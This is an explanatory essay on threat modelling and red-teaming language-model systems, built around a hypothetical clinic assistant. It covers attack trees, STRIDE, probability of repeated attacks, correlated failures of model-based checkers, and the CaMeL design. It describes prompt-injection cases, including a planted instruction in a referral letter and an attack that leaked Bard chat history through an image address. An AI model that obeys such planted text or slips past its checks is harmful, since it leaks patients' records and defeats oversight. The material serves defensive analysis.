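# Threat trees and red-teaming: finding threats to AI systems that behave at random

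## Threat trees, red-teaming and what random behaviour changes

In threat modelling, security engineers work out how a system could cause or suffer a specified harm. Each way this could happen is called a threat. There are two broad methods for finding threats. In architecture analysis, an analyst studies the system's components, the data that passes between them and the permissions each one holds, and lists what could go wrong. The analyst often arranges this list as a threat tree, a diagram with the harm at its root and the steps towards it as branches. In red-teaming, testers attack the running system as an adversary would and record what fails. Both methods predate language models, which make them harder to apply because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

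Suppose a clinic gives its doctors an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant can read patient records and documents from outside the clinic, such as referral letters and insurers' forms, and it can send messages. The harm to prevent is a patient's record reaching somebody with no right to see it. One obvious threat is that an outsider hides a sentence in a referral letter telling the assistant to mail the record to a certain address, and the model obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it should have treated as data. The clinic is hypothetical, but *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyses a similar healthcare assistant, which answers patients' and clinicians' questions, draws on health records and calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

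### Drawing the system

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which maps where data is stored and where it moves. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the method as Microsoft practised it, with five main symbols. A rectangle is an interactor (a person or outside system at the edge of the map), a circle is a process (a running program), two parallel lines are a data store, and a one-way arrow is a data flow. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parts of the system that should be trusted to different degrees.

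A first sketch of the clinic would have the doctor and the outside correspondents as interactors, the patient records as a store, and two processes. One process is the language model, which only turns text into text. The other is the program around it, which assembles the text for the model, reads the reply and carries out any action the reply calls for, such as sending a message. This sketch breaks one of the rules of thumb that Hernan and colleagues give: data does not come out of thin air, so every store needs somebody who writes to it. The clinic's record-keeping software has to go in as a third process. Nine flows then connect the parts:

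- requests from the doctor to the program, and answers back
- documents from outside correspondents to the program, and messages back
- text from the program to the model, and replies back
- records from the store to the program
- notes from the doctor to the record-keeping software, and from there to the store

The trust boundaries take more judgement, and Hernan and colleagues call them perhaps the most subjective element of all. The outside correspondents clearly belong beyond a trust boundary. The analyst draws them as empty rectangles, because an attacker there can act however he likes and need not use the clinic's software. It is less obvious where to put the assistant. In an exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), students draw an AI agent as a process with a separate trust boundary between it and each tool it calls. At the clinic, that would mean one boundary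 between the assistant and the records and another between the assistant and the message tool.

Sources disagree about how to treat data flows inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones, counts every flow between zones as a potential attack path, and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. Hernan and colleagues would give the inner flows less attention but would still check them, since the analyst may have put the boundary in the wrong place, for example if a database turns out to be on another machine. There is more reason for this caution with a language model, because the doctor's request and the stranger's letter reach it in a single stream of text, and no boundary on the diagram separates them inside the model.

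### Six questions for each element

After drawing the map, the analyst checks which of six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE, apply to each element. Each kind violates a property that a secure system should have, and applies only to certain elements.

| Category | Property that fails | Elements it applies to | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Interactors, processes | A stranger logs in as a doctor |
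| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows | Somebody adds a sentence to a referral letter in transit |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Interactors, processes | A doctor denies having requested a message, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows | The assistant mails a record to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, stores, flows | A flood of long documents leaves the assistant unable to answer |
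| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Processes | A correspondent with no access to records gets the assistant to fetch one |

Three processes with six threats each make 18, the store and nine flows with three each make 30, and the two interactors with two each make 4, so the clinic's small diagram yields 52 candidate threats from its element types alone. A list this long is normal. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, one tiny component produces at least 18, many or most of which do not matter in practice. The main work is going through the candidates and deciding which ones do.

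The exercise is good at making sure that nobody skips an element, but weaker at finding threats that involve several elements at once. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that a system is immune to a threat just because each of its components is, and say that threats often appear only when components are combined. Microsoft publishes separate advice for machine learning, but its general guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, recommends STRIDE to novices and warns that it may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

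Pulivarti, Wagner and colleagues (2024) make a related complaint in *Cybersecurity Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They applied STRIDE to a gene-sequencing laboratory and a research partner, and found that the resulting list does not show how a threat becomes a real risk. An entry may look alarming even though an attacker would first have to get past three other defences. They used trees to show those steps.

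### From a list to a tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the idea with the example of a safe. The root of the tree is the goal, opening the safe. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it opens easily later. These form an OR branch, since any one of them is enough. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND branch because somebody has to listen in and the owner has to say the combination aloud. A step that the analyst does not break down further is a leaf.

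Some steps also have to come in a particular order, which AND alone cannot express. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines another branch, the ordered AND, which succeeds only if its steps succeed in sequence. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a file server by first gaining an ordinary user's privileges and then using a software flaw to become administrator, steps that would make no sense in reverse.

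A tree for the clinic, written as an outline, could look like this:

- A patient's record reaches an outsider (OR)
  - Planted instruction (ordered AND)
    - The model has both texts in front of it (AND)
      - the outsider's letter
      - the patient's record
    - The model follows the instruction in the letter and calls for a message
    - The program sends the message
  - Stolen login (ordered AND)
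    - The outsider obtains a doctor's password
    - The outsider asks the assistant for the record
  - Slip with no attacker (ordered AND)
    - A doctor asks the assistant to write to a colleague elsewhere
    - The model puts in the wrong patient's record
    - The program sends the message

Three paths lead to the root, each a set of steps that together run from an entry point to the harm. The tree is surely incomplete. To build a tree, Schneier recommends writing down every attack that comes to mind, giving the tree to someone else to add more, and repeating this, possibly for months. He concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

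Reusing old trees helps people remember threats they might otherwise forget. Microsoft kept ready-made trees for each type of element and used their leaves as questions. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, one such question revealed that a salesman could submit the same valid sales figures twice and win a trip to Hawaii, an attack that all their earlier discussion had missed. *Attack Trees* (2014), a textbook chapter that shares Schneier's title, allows for using trees both to find threats and to organise threats found by other means.

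Once the tree exists, the analyst can assign values to the leaves and work upwards. In the simplest version, each leaf is either possible or impossible. An OR branch is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND branch is possible only if all of its children are. If the leaves have costs instead, an OR branch takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND branch takes the sum of its children's costs. The cheapest attack on Schneier's safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten that person.

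Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly score each leaf in the tree for their healthcare assistant, using part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. The score depends on how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user has to do something. An OR branch takes the highest score among its children, while AND and ordered AND branches take the lowest. In one of their worked examples, the attacker can get a foothold in two ways, which score 2.8 and 1.6, and the injection that follows scores 2.1. The path therefore scores 2.1, the lower of 2.8 and 2.1.

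The four ingredients do not include how often the model complies. This matters little for a password or a network connection. But two leaves in the clinic's tree, following the letter's instruction and putting in the wrong record, are things the language model does only some of the time. Marking both as "possible" is correct, but it does not tell the clinic whether to expect them daily or once in a century.

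### Starting from the loss

Some analysts start from control instead of from components. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering technique, and STPA-Sec adapts it to security. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. The analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them; they model who or what controls what; they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would bring about a hazard; and they look for scenarios in which such a command occurs. At the clinic, the loss is a breach of a patient's confidentiality, and the hazard is any state in which a record is open to the wrong person. An unsafe control action would be the assistant ordering a message that contains a record to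 be sent to somebody with no right to read it. Using the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), analysts ask what happens if each command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. In the last step, STPA-Sec covers attacks as well as accidents. This is a fairly small change, since Young and Leveson, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue that safety and security people share the job of preventing losses, and Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent.

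### Attacking the running system

Red-teaming requires a running assistant, whereas the work described so far can be done on paper. Walsh and colleagues describe it as a structured approach in which a group takes an adversary's perspective to find ways of attacking a system. The structure consists of four decisions.

The testers first fix an objective specific enough that they can tell when they have met it, such as "Get the record of an invented patient into a mailbox that we control". "See whether the assistant is safe" is too vague. An objective like the mailbox one addresses two criticisms of red-teaming for generative AI that Walsh and colleagues report from earlier research at their own institute: testers tend to attack the model alone and neglect the system around it, and their findings often lack a connection to real-world harm.

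Access comes next, meaning what the testers may know and interact with. A tester who can only post letters to the clinic has the same access as an outsider. One who can also read the assistant's standing instructions will probably find more, but those findings apply to a better-informed attacker.

The testers need to define an attempt. It could be one letter or a correspondence of ten, and the assistant could start afresh each time or remember the last try. The testers may work through a fixed list of attacks, or they may use an adaptive attack, studying each failure and revising the attack in response to the defence they meet. They also have to decide how many attempts to make, and that number matters a great deal.

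Last, they need a scoring rule, preferably written beforehand. The attack succeeds if a record reaches the mailbox. If the model tries to send the message but a filter blocks it, a careful team records both the model's failure and the system's success in stopping the attack. Some objectives are harder to check. Deciding whether medical advice is dangerous, for example, requires a human or machine judge, and judges make mistakes.

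At the end, the team might report that 2 of 100 attempts succeeded. The meaning of that figure depends on why the other 98 failed.

### Two difficulties that people run together

People often blame randomness for two separate difficulties in testing language models. Solving one would not solve the other.

One difficulty is that a system's output can vary between runs, for several reasons. The best known is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling step draws one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can have the system always take the most probable token instead, but the output may still vary because of the serving hardware. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001,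 while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many users' requests in one batch may add in a different order when the batch changes. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

Changing environments and model updates also make Tuesday's result differ from Monday's, though neither is strictly randomness. If the clinic's records have changed overnight, the assistant is reading a different input, and if the supplier has replaced the model, the clinic has a different system. Testers can deal with sampling by repeating the test and counting the results, but repeating it on the old model won't show how the new one behaves.

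The other difficulty is that nobody can list which inputs cause which behaviour. If the clinic removes all variation, the model gives exactly one reply to each input, so a letter that fails once will always fail. But the same letter with a comma moved is a new input, and it might work every time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible letters a hundred tokens long. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to try, and an analyst can't avoid the search by reading the program. In ordinary software, an analyst can find the line that decides whether to send a message and see what it depends on, but a language model has no such line. Walsh and colleagues write that such systems replace explicit logic with statistical models, and programmed rules with what the model learned from data.

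Everybody knows what a die can do and how often, even though each roll is random. A deterministic language model would be perfectly repeatable, but its behaviour would still be largely unknown. For security, not knowing what a system can do is arguably worse than randomness. Hernan and colleagues pointed out that, for software flaws in general, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening at random may look irrelevant, but an attacker deliberately sets up the conditions for it.

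### What 2% means

Variation between runs at least has simple mathematics. Call the probability that one attempt with a given attack produces the failure the per-attempt success rate, *p*. The k-attempt success rate is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts produces it. A single attempt misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

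k-attempt success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% for ten attempts, slightly more than 50% for 35, and about 87% for a hundred. The 2% figure for a single letter therefore understates the clinic's risk if nothing stops the outsider from sending a hundred.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, and the two difficulties differ on this point. Suppose testers at two clinics each write a hundred letters, and both report that a letter picked at random succeeds 2% of the time. At the first clinic the model varies between runs, and every letter has a 2% chance on every try. At the second the model is deterministic, so two of the letters always work and the other 98 never do. If an outsider picks one letter at random and sends it a hundred times, he has about an 87% chance of getting the record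 at the first clinic and a 2% chance at the second. If he sends each of the hundred letters once, his chance at the first clinic is still about 87%, but he is certain to get the record at the second.

### Paths and triggers

The two letters that always work are triggers. A trigger is the particular input or circumstance that makes a model take a step on a path. On the branch of the tree with no attacker, the trigger might be two patients with the same surname.

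An analyst can find the path from the planted letter to the leaked record without running anything. The diagram shows that letters come in, records are within reach and messages go out, so the analyst only has to assume the worst case, in which the model could produce any output its interface allows. But the diagram doesn't show the trigger, meaning the wording that makes the model comply, or how often that wording works. Testers can find triggers, and when they do, they also show that the path is open. If they try a hundred letters and all of them fail, the result covers only those letters, and testing letters alone gives no information about the stolen password. It is therefore useful to assess separately how many of the paths and how many of the triggers each method can find.

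## Theory: what a threat tree can establish about a system with a random component

The simplest way to state what a whole tree means is to list its paths. Schneier gave his trees no formal meaning, and Mantel and Probst (2019) recall that other researchers criticised this ambiguity, which several later papers cleared up. One of those papers, Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees*, also works out which calculations on a tree are sound.

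### The list behind the drawing

Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a collection of leaves that together suffice for the root. A tree's meaning is the set of all its attacks, which an analyst can work out starting from the leaves. Each leaf has one attack with a single step. At an OR branch, the analyst pools the children's attacks. At an AND branch, the analyst merges one attack from each child, in every combination, so a branch whose two children have two and three attacks has six. The clinic's tree has three attacks, one for each path. The stolen-login attack, for example, consists of the doctor's password and the outsider's request for the record.

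A list of attacks leaves out the order of the steps, so an analyst who uses ordered AND branches has to record that order separately. It also leaves out the headings between the root and the leaves, which Mauw and Oostdijk drop on purpose because they regard them as reflecting only how the analyst happened to organise the work. Two analysts can draw trees of different shapes that contain the same attacks, and Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two rewriting rules are enough to turn either tree into the other. The way to tell whether one analyst found more than another is therefore to compare their lists of attacks.

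### Passing probabilities up the tree

Suppose each leaf has a probability, and the leaves are independent. The probability of an AND branch is then the product of its children's probabilities. If an OR branch has two children with probabilities *p* and *q*, its probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the chance that at least one of them happens.

These rules can give different answers for the same set of attacks, depending on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose a letter has a 50% chance of reaching the model and contains two planted sentences, each with a 50% chance of working. If "letter arrives" appears once, above a choice between the two sentences, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. If the analyst draws two complete attacks, each with its own "letter arrives", each has a 25% chance and the OR rule gives 43.75%. The first answer is right, because there is only one letter and the second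 tree treats its arrival as two independent events.

Mauw and Oostdijk rule this out by requiring the AND rule to distribute over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition, so that *x* AND (*y* OR *z*) always has the same value as (*x* AND *y*) OR (*x* AND *z*). The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition. So does the probability of the single most likely attack, which *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) lists among the typical measures. That probability is 25% for both versions of the letter tree, but it underestimates the chance that something goes wrong because it ignores every other attack.

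### Complete relative to a diagram and a harm

A threat tree can be complete for a given diagram and a given harm. In the clinic's case, the harm is a record reaching an outsider. The diagram has finitely many elements and flows, so an analyst can trace every route from the record store to an outsider and make sure the tree has a branch for each. A colleague can check the result.

The check can't detect a flow that is missing from the diagram. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, describes an attack on Bard, then Google's chatbot. A malicious document contained instructions for Bard to display an image from the attacker's website, with the chat history written into the image's address. Loading the image sent the history to the attacker. The clinic's diagram shows answers going only to the doctor. If the doctor's screen loads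 images from the web, those answers can also leave the building, and a tree that passed the check is missing that path.

The choice of root also limits the tree. Schneier drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program, and pointed out that forging a signature would need another tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw three for their healthcare assistant: interference with medical procedures, leakage of health records and disruption of access. Under leakage they include an attack in which an outsider works out, without obtaining any records, that a particular patient's data was used to train the model. That alone can breach confidentiality. The clinic's root doesn't cover this attack, so an analyst could keep refining its branches without adding it.

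No outside standard settles whether a tree is complete in any stronger sense. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues asked participants to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare platform. The researchers used the experts' model as the baseline but conceded that they could not prove it exhaustive or correct.

### Assuming that the model could output anything

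nccdavid has a version of the worst-case treatment called Models-As-Threat-Actors. The analyst imagines an attacker sitting where the model sits, lists everything that the model can reach, and asks whether the designers would have given that attacker the same access.

One of nccdavid's examples is a model that compares financial records and can read several users' data at once, although each user may see only their own. Under this method, the analyst assumes that any user who can send input to the model can read all of those records. The remedy is to use ordinary access controls to restrict the model to what the current user may see, and to treat the internal interfaces it calls as if they were public.

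The clinic's assistant can request records, send messages and answer the doctor. In the worst case, any record it can request may go to any address it can write to. If it can open all of the clinic's 20,000 records, all 20,000 are exposed. If the program lets it open only the record of the patient now in the room, only that record is exposed. The analyst can work out both numbers from the assistant's permissions, without sending it any letters. Nobody could list all the letters that might set off a leak, but the list of permissions is short and already exists because the clinic needed it to set up the system.

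The bound also does not depend on whether the system samples its words at random or always takes the most probable one. It still holds if the supplier replaces the model, provided the permissions stay the same.

This depends on describing the full interface between the model and the rest of the system. Some program has to interpret the text a model produces, and nccdavid describes attacks that work through malformed output, such as an extra comma in a table that the next program misreads. "Any output" therefore has to include text that the programmers never meant as a command, as well as no output at all. In another of nccdavid's examples, a model is supposed to shut down a factory when conditions threaten lives. In the worst case it never does so, or does so constantly, and nccdavid recommends separate deterministic checks for conditions already known to be dangerous.

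Being this cautious means treating every permission as a threat. The tree is the same whether a model obeys half of all planted instructions or one in a million. At the clinic, the path from letter to leak stays open as long as the assistant can read letters and records and write to outsiders, which is what the clinic bought it to do. nccdavid concedes that the safest arrangement, a model that takes text from a user and returns a response with no other access, is of limited use and unlikely to last. An analyst with forty open paths needs another way to decide which to close first.

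### Scoring a tree for leaked health records

Nagaraja and Bahsi rank paths by score and illustrate the method with a small tree for leaked records. The attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting the connection, and then inject a prompt. The first step is an OR branch, and an ordered AND joins it to the second.

Their score for a leaf is 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*. The factors stand, in order, for the proximity, complexity, privileges and user involvement described earlier, and each has a few fixed values. A malicious user works over the network, faces low complexity, needs an ordinary account and needs nobody's help, so the score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The paper scores the same leaves as part of a larger tree:

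| Leaf | Attack complexity | Privileges needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Low | Low | 2.84 |
| Intercepted connection | High | None | 2.22 |
| Prompt injection, low complexity | Low | None | 3.89 |
| Prompt injection, high complexity | High | None | 2.22 |

Prompt injection has two rows because its complexity depends on how the attacker got in. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the complexity shared by most of the ways in, and treat a tie as high. Here one way in has low complexity and the other has high, so the injection scores 2.22. The OR branch takes the higher of 2.84 and 2.22, which is 2.84. The ordered AND takes the lower of 2.84 and the injection's 2.22, so the path scores 2.22. Adding the impact of a leak gives an overall severity of 5.9 out of 10.

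Nagaraja and Bahsi call the rule for ties conservative, but it understates the threat because it chooses High complexity, which means a harder attack and so a lower score. If the tie went the other way, the path would score 2.84 and the severity would be 6.5. A worse problem is that giving the attacker a second way in lowers the score, although an extra option can't make a real attack harder. With the intercepted connection removed from the tree, a malicious user is the only way in, and the path also scores 2.84. The majority rule causes this problem, since taking maximums and minimums alone would never produce it.

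Nagaraja and Bahsi take the values for the leaves from CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws. For each leaf, they look for a flaw that works in a similar way and use its score, or the worst score if several flaws fit. Many attacks on language models have no entry in CVE. For those, they argue by analogy from flaws with similar preconditions, such as a failure to keep users' cached data apart, and record their reasons. They give no score to one important condition, that the model memorised patients' records during training. They assume it as part of the scenario because the scale has no factor for it.

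In Nagaraja and Bahsi's results, 13 of the 15 branches have a severity of exactly 7.5. They explain that most of the attacks share the same profile (network access, low complexity, no privileges) and that each goal has one fixed impact. They suggest paying more attention to how scores change when the clinic adds defences, and that part of the analysis is more informative. On the path for prompt injection against medical procedures, hardening one of the five ways in reduces the score only from 3.89 to 2.84, because the attacker can use another. Hardening all five reduces it to 1.62, and also requiring human approval does not reduce it further.

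The scores move in steps. Cleaning the input before the model reads it raises the injection's complexity rating from low to high, which lowers its score from 3.89 to 2.22. The drop is the same whether the cleaning stops half of the planted instructions or nearly all of them.

### What happens to a 2% leaf

Suppose the model in the clinic's tree follows a planted instruction 2% of the time, independently on each try, and the other leaves on that path are certain. By the k-attempt formula, the path's chance of success rises from 2% for one letter to about 87% for a hundred. The tree is the same in both cases, because a single probability on the leaf doesn't include how many tries the attacker gets.

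That number depends partly on the architecture. If the program accepts at most five letters from each correspondent, the chance falls to about 10%. But an outsider who can invent twenty correspondents can still send a hundred letters. Schneier insisted that analysts combine trees with knowledge about attackers, including their skill, money and tolerance of risk. For a leaf like this one, analysts should also consider the number of attempts an attacker can make. Nagaraja and Bahsi come close to including it when they make missing rate limits a leaf for attacks that extract training data, but they give that leaf a single score and have no such leaf for the ways into the prompt channel.

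With two uncertain leaves, the order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose a filter checks outgoing messages and misses 10% of the leaks, again independently. The model and the filter have to fail on the same letter, so one letter succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%, and at least one of a hundred succeeds with probability of about 18%. Calculating the hundred-attempt probability for each leaf first gives 87% for the model and almost 100% for the filter, and multiplying those gives 87%, which is too high because it includes cases where the two fail on different letters. That method would be right if the attacker kept his progress from one try to the next, as he does when he steals a password and then looks for a way to use it, but the tree would show the same AND symbol in both cases.

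On the path without an attacker, each message the clinic sends in its ordinary work counts as an attempt. If the model puts the wrong record into one message in 100,000 and the clinic sends 400 messages a day, the clinic should expect a leak about every 250 days.

### Two safeguards, one model

The calculation with the filter assumed that the two failures were independent, which is a reasonable starting point if the filter is a simple program that searches for patients' names. Suppose instead that the clinic uses a second copy of the same language model to read the letter and the outgoing message and decide whether to stop the message.

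In tests, 2% of letters fool the assistant and 2% fool the checker. Multiplying gives 0.04%, or one letter in 2,500. But the two copies learned from the same data and may have the same blind spots. Out of 10,000 letters, 200 fool the assistant and 200 fool the checker, and the risk depends on the overlap:

| Letters that fool both | Chance per letter | Chance after 100 letters picked at random |
|---|---|---|
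| 4 (independent failures) | 0.04% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 200 (identical failures) | 2% | 87% |

All three rows fit the same test results. In the last one, the checker adds nothing. To find out which row applies, the testers would have to try the checker on letters that have already fooled the assistant, because they need the probability that the checker fails *given* that the assistant has failed.

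An analyst can represent a shared blind spot by giving it its own leaf and placing that leaf under both safeguards, but the usual bottom-up calculation then gives the wrong answer. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) explains that a bottom-up procedure uses only what lies below the current branch, so it doesn't account for a neighbouring branch that uses the same leaf. If the blind spot has a probability of 2% and is the only cause of either failure, the procedure puts the chance of both safeguards failing at 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, when the true figure is 2%. The paper proves that computing such measures exactly is NP-hard once branches share leaves, so the running time of every known exact method can explode as trees grow.

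*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* shows that the quick calculation still works for a class of measures, including maximums and minimums, that don't change when a leaf is counted twice. For probabilities, one option is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the chance of each event depends on others. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes this method's running time as acceptable in practice. With either method, somebody still has to measure the overlap.

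The worst-case treatment avoids the question by not counting the checker as a defence. If a model can output anything, it can output "allow", so adding one checker or five closes no paths in the tree. nccdavid takes much the same view of "watchdog" models that monitor other models, accepting them as an additional layer but not as the main defence. The worst-case treatment ignores the benefit of a checker that stops 98% of leaks, but it does show that closing the path for good takes a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

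### Closing a path whatever the model outputs

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a design for such a check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the job between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan and makes all the tool calls.

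Suppose the doctor asks the clinic's assistant to answer a referral letter with the patient's latest results. The privileged model writes four steps: fetch the letter, have the quarantined model find the reply address, fetch the results, and send them to that address. It writes these without seeing the letter, so a sentence hidden there can't add a fifth step. But that sentence can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the plan would send the results to the wrong person even though the models are separated.

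The interpreter therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The clinic could require that the address on any message containing a record come from the doctor or the clinic's own directory. The interpreter would then block the message to the attacker, because that address came from the letter.

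Whatever address the quarantined model returns, the interpreter attaches the label, and the model can't change it. This makes "the program sends the message" impossible on this path of the tree, which closes it. The 2%, the number of letters and the overlap between two models' blind spots no longer matter.

The policy would also refuse an honest reply if the correspondent's address appeared only in his letter. Nikolaou and colleagues measured this sort of wrongful refusal on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, with a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks. In 22 others, the model's plan failed to do what the user wanted, which the policies didn't cause. CaMeL blocked at least 17 tasks.

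The guarantee doesn't cover the whole tree. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL assumes a benign user request. An outsider with a stolen login writes that request himself, so the clinic's second path stays open. The third path, in which the wrong patient's record goes to a colleague with no right to it, closes if the policy checks who may read the record, but not if it checks only where the address came from. The labels also depend on somebody deciding which tools to trust. If an attacker can edit the clinic's directory, his address will carry a trusted label.

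An attack can reach a person through the assistant's text, without a tool call. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The assistant may repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user may follow it. They also describe side-channel leaks, in which the system's observable behaviour reveals a secret. If a plan fetches a harmless web page as many times as some confidential number, anyone who can read that page's access log can learn the number by counting the fetches.

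A system can make only permitted calls and still cause harm through their order, or by leaving one out. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the entire plan before it runs. They tested it on seven unsafe plans for an assistant that handles security alerts, including one that cut a computer off from the network without human approval and one that never cut it off. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are, because the researchers designed the cases to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

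## Theory: what repeated testing can establish about a random system

When an analyst writes 2% on a leaf of a threat tree, the number usually comes from testers who run the system many times and count the failures. How many runs they need depends on how rare the failure is and whether every run has the same chance of failing. We start with the easy case, in which every run does.

### The rule of three

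Testers who want a 95% chance of seeing a failure of probability *p* at least once need to get (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it, down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A failure that happens 10% of the time takes 29 runs, one at 2% takes 149, and one at 0.1% takes 2,995.

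The same calculation can be run backwards to bound the failure rate after *n* runs have all gone well. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so testers can treat 3/*n* as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, so a clinic that sends 400 messages a day could pass such a test and still have almost four failures daily.

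The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate, not a best guess. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a formula of Laplace's that estimates the chance of failure on the next run as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean runs, or about 0.33% after 300. Unlike the rule of three, Laplace's formula assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before testing began.

Testing can easily miss rare failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run has a 99% chance of not occurring in 1,000 test runs. If people then use the system a million times, they should expect the failure about ten times. Testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it before release.

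Seeing a few attempts succeed doesn't remove the uncertainty either. If 2 of 100 succeed, the standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. For an outsider who sends a hundred letters, each an independent try, the chance of getting a record then ranges from 22% to near certainty.

As with the two clinics' letters, the result depends on what the testers repeat. Testers who send one letter 300 times can bound the rate for that letter only. With 300 random letters sent once each, they can bound only the average rate across letters.

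### When the average hides two kinds of task

Averages cause trouble whenever attacks or targets differ. Say that an attacker has many tasks he would like the clinic's assistant to carry out, such as mailing out a record or cancelling an appointment. On half of them each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and on the other half he has no chance at all. The average is 10%. Somebody who puts 10% into the k-attempt formula will predict 93% success after 25 attempts per task, but the true figure is about 50%:

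| Attempts per task | Prediction from the 10% average | True share of tasks that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 25 | 93% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

When success rates differ between tasks, the average rate always overestimates how often repeated attempts will succeed, because some of the extra attempts go to tasks the attacker has already broken and others to tasks the attacker will never break. Anyone who depends on a vulnerable task still faces a high risk, since at least one of 25 attempts on it succeeds 99.6% of the time.

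Testers who try each task once can't detect the problem, because 10% of their attempts succeed either way. They need to repeat each task. If they try 100 tasks ten times each and every task has a 10% success rate, about 35 tasks should show no successes. If half the tasks have a 20% rate and the other half zero, about 55 should. Testers with a thousand attempts therefore learn more about repeated attacks if they spread them over fewer tasks and keep the results for each task separate.

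### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

So far the testers have known which failure they were looking for. They may worry more about kinds of failure they haven't seen. A thousand letters might get the assistant to mail a record to a stranger, copy one patient's results into another's summary, and delete a note. Someone then has to decide whether a thousand letters were enough to reveal most of the ways it can fail.

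Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count insect species in a rainforest. They can't catch every insect, so they use the ones they caught to estimate how many species they missed. Böhme applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the tested program on them. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tested program did with it. His main hypothesis is that almost all the information about unseen species comes from the rare ones that turned up. A long list of species that each turned up once suggests that there are more, whereas a species that turned up 500 times doesn't help estimate how many are missing.

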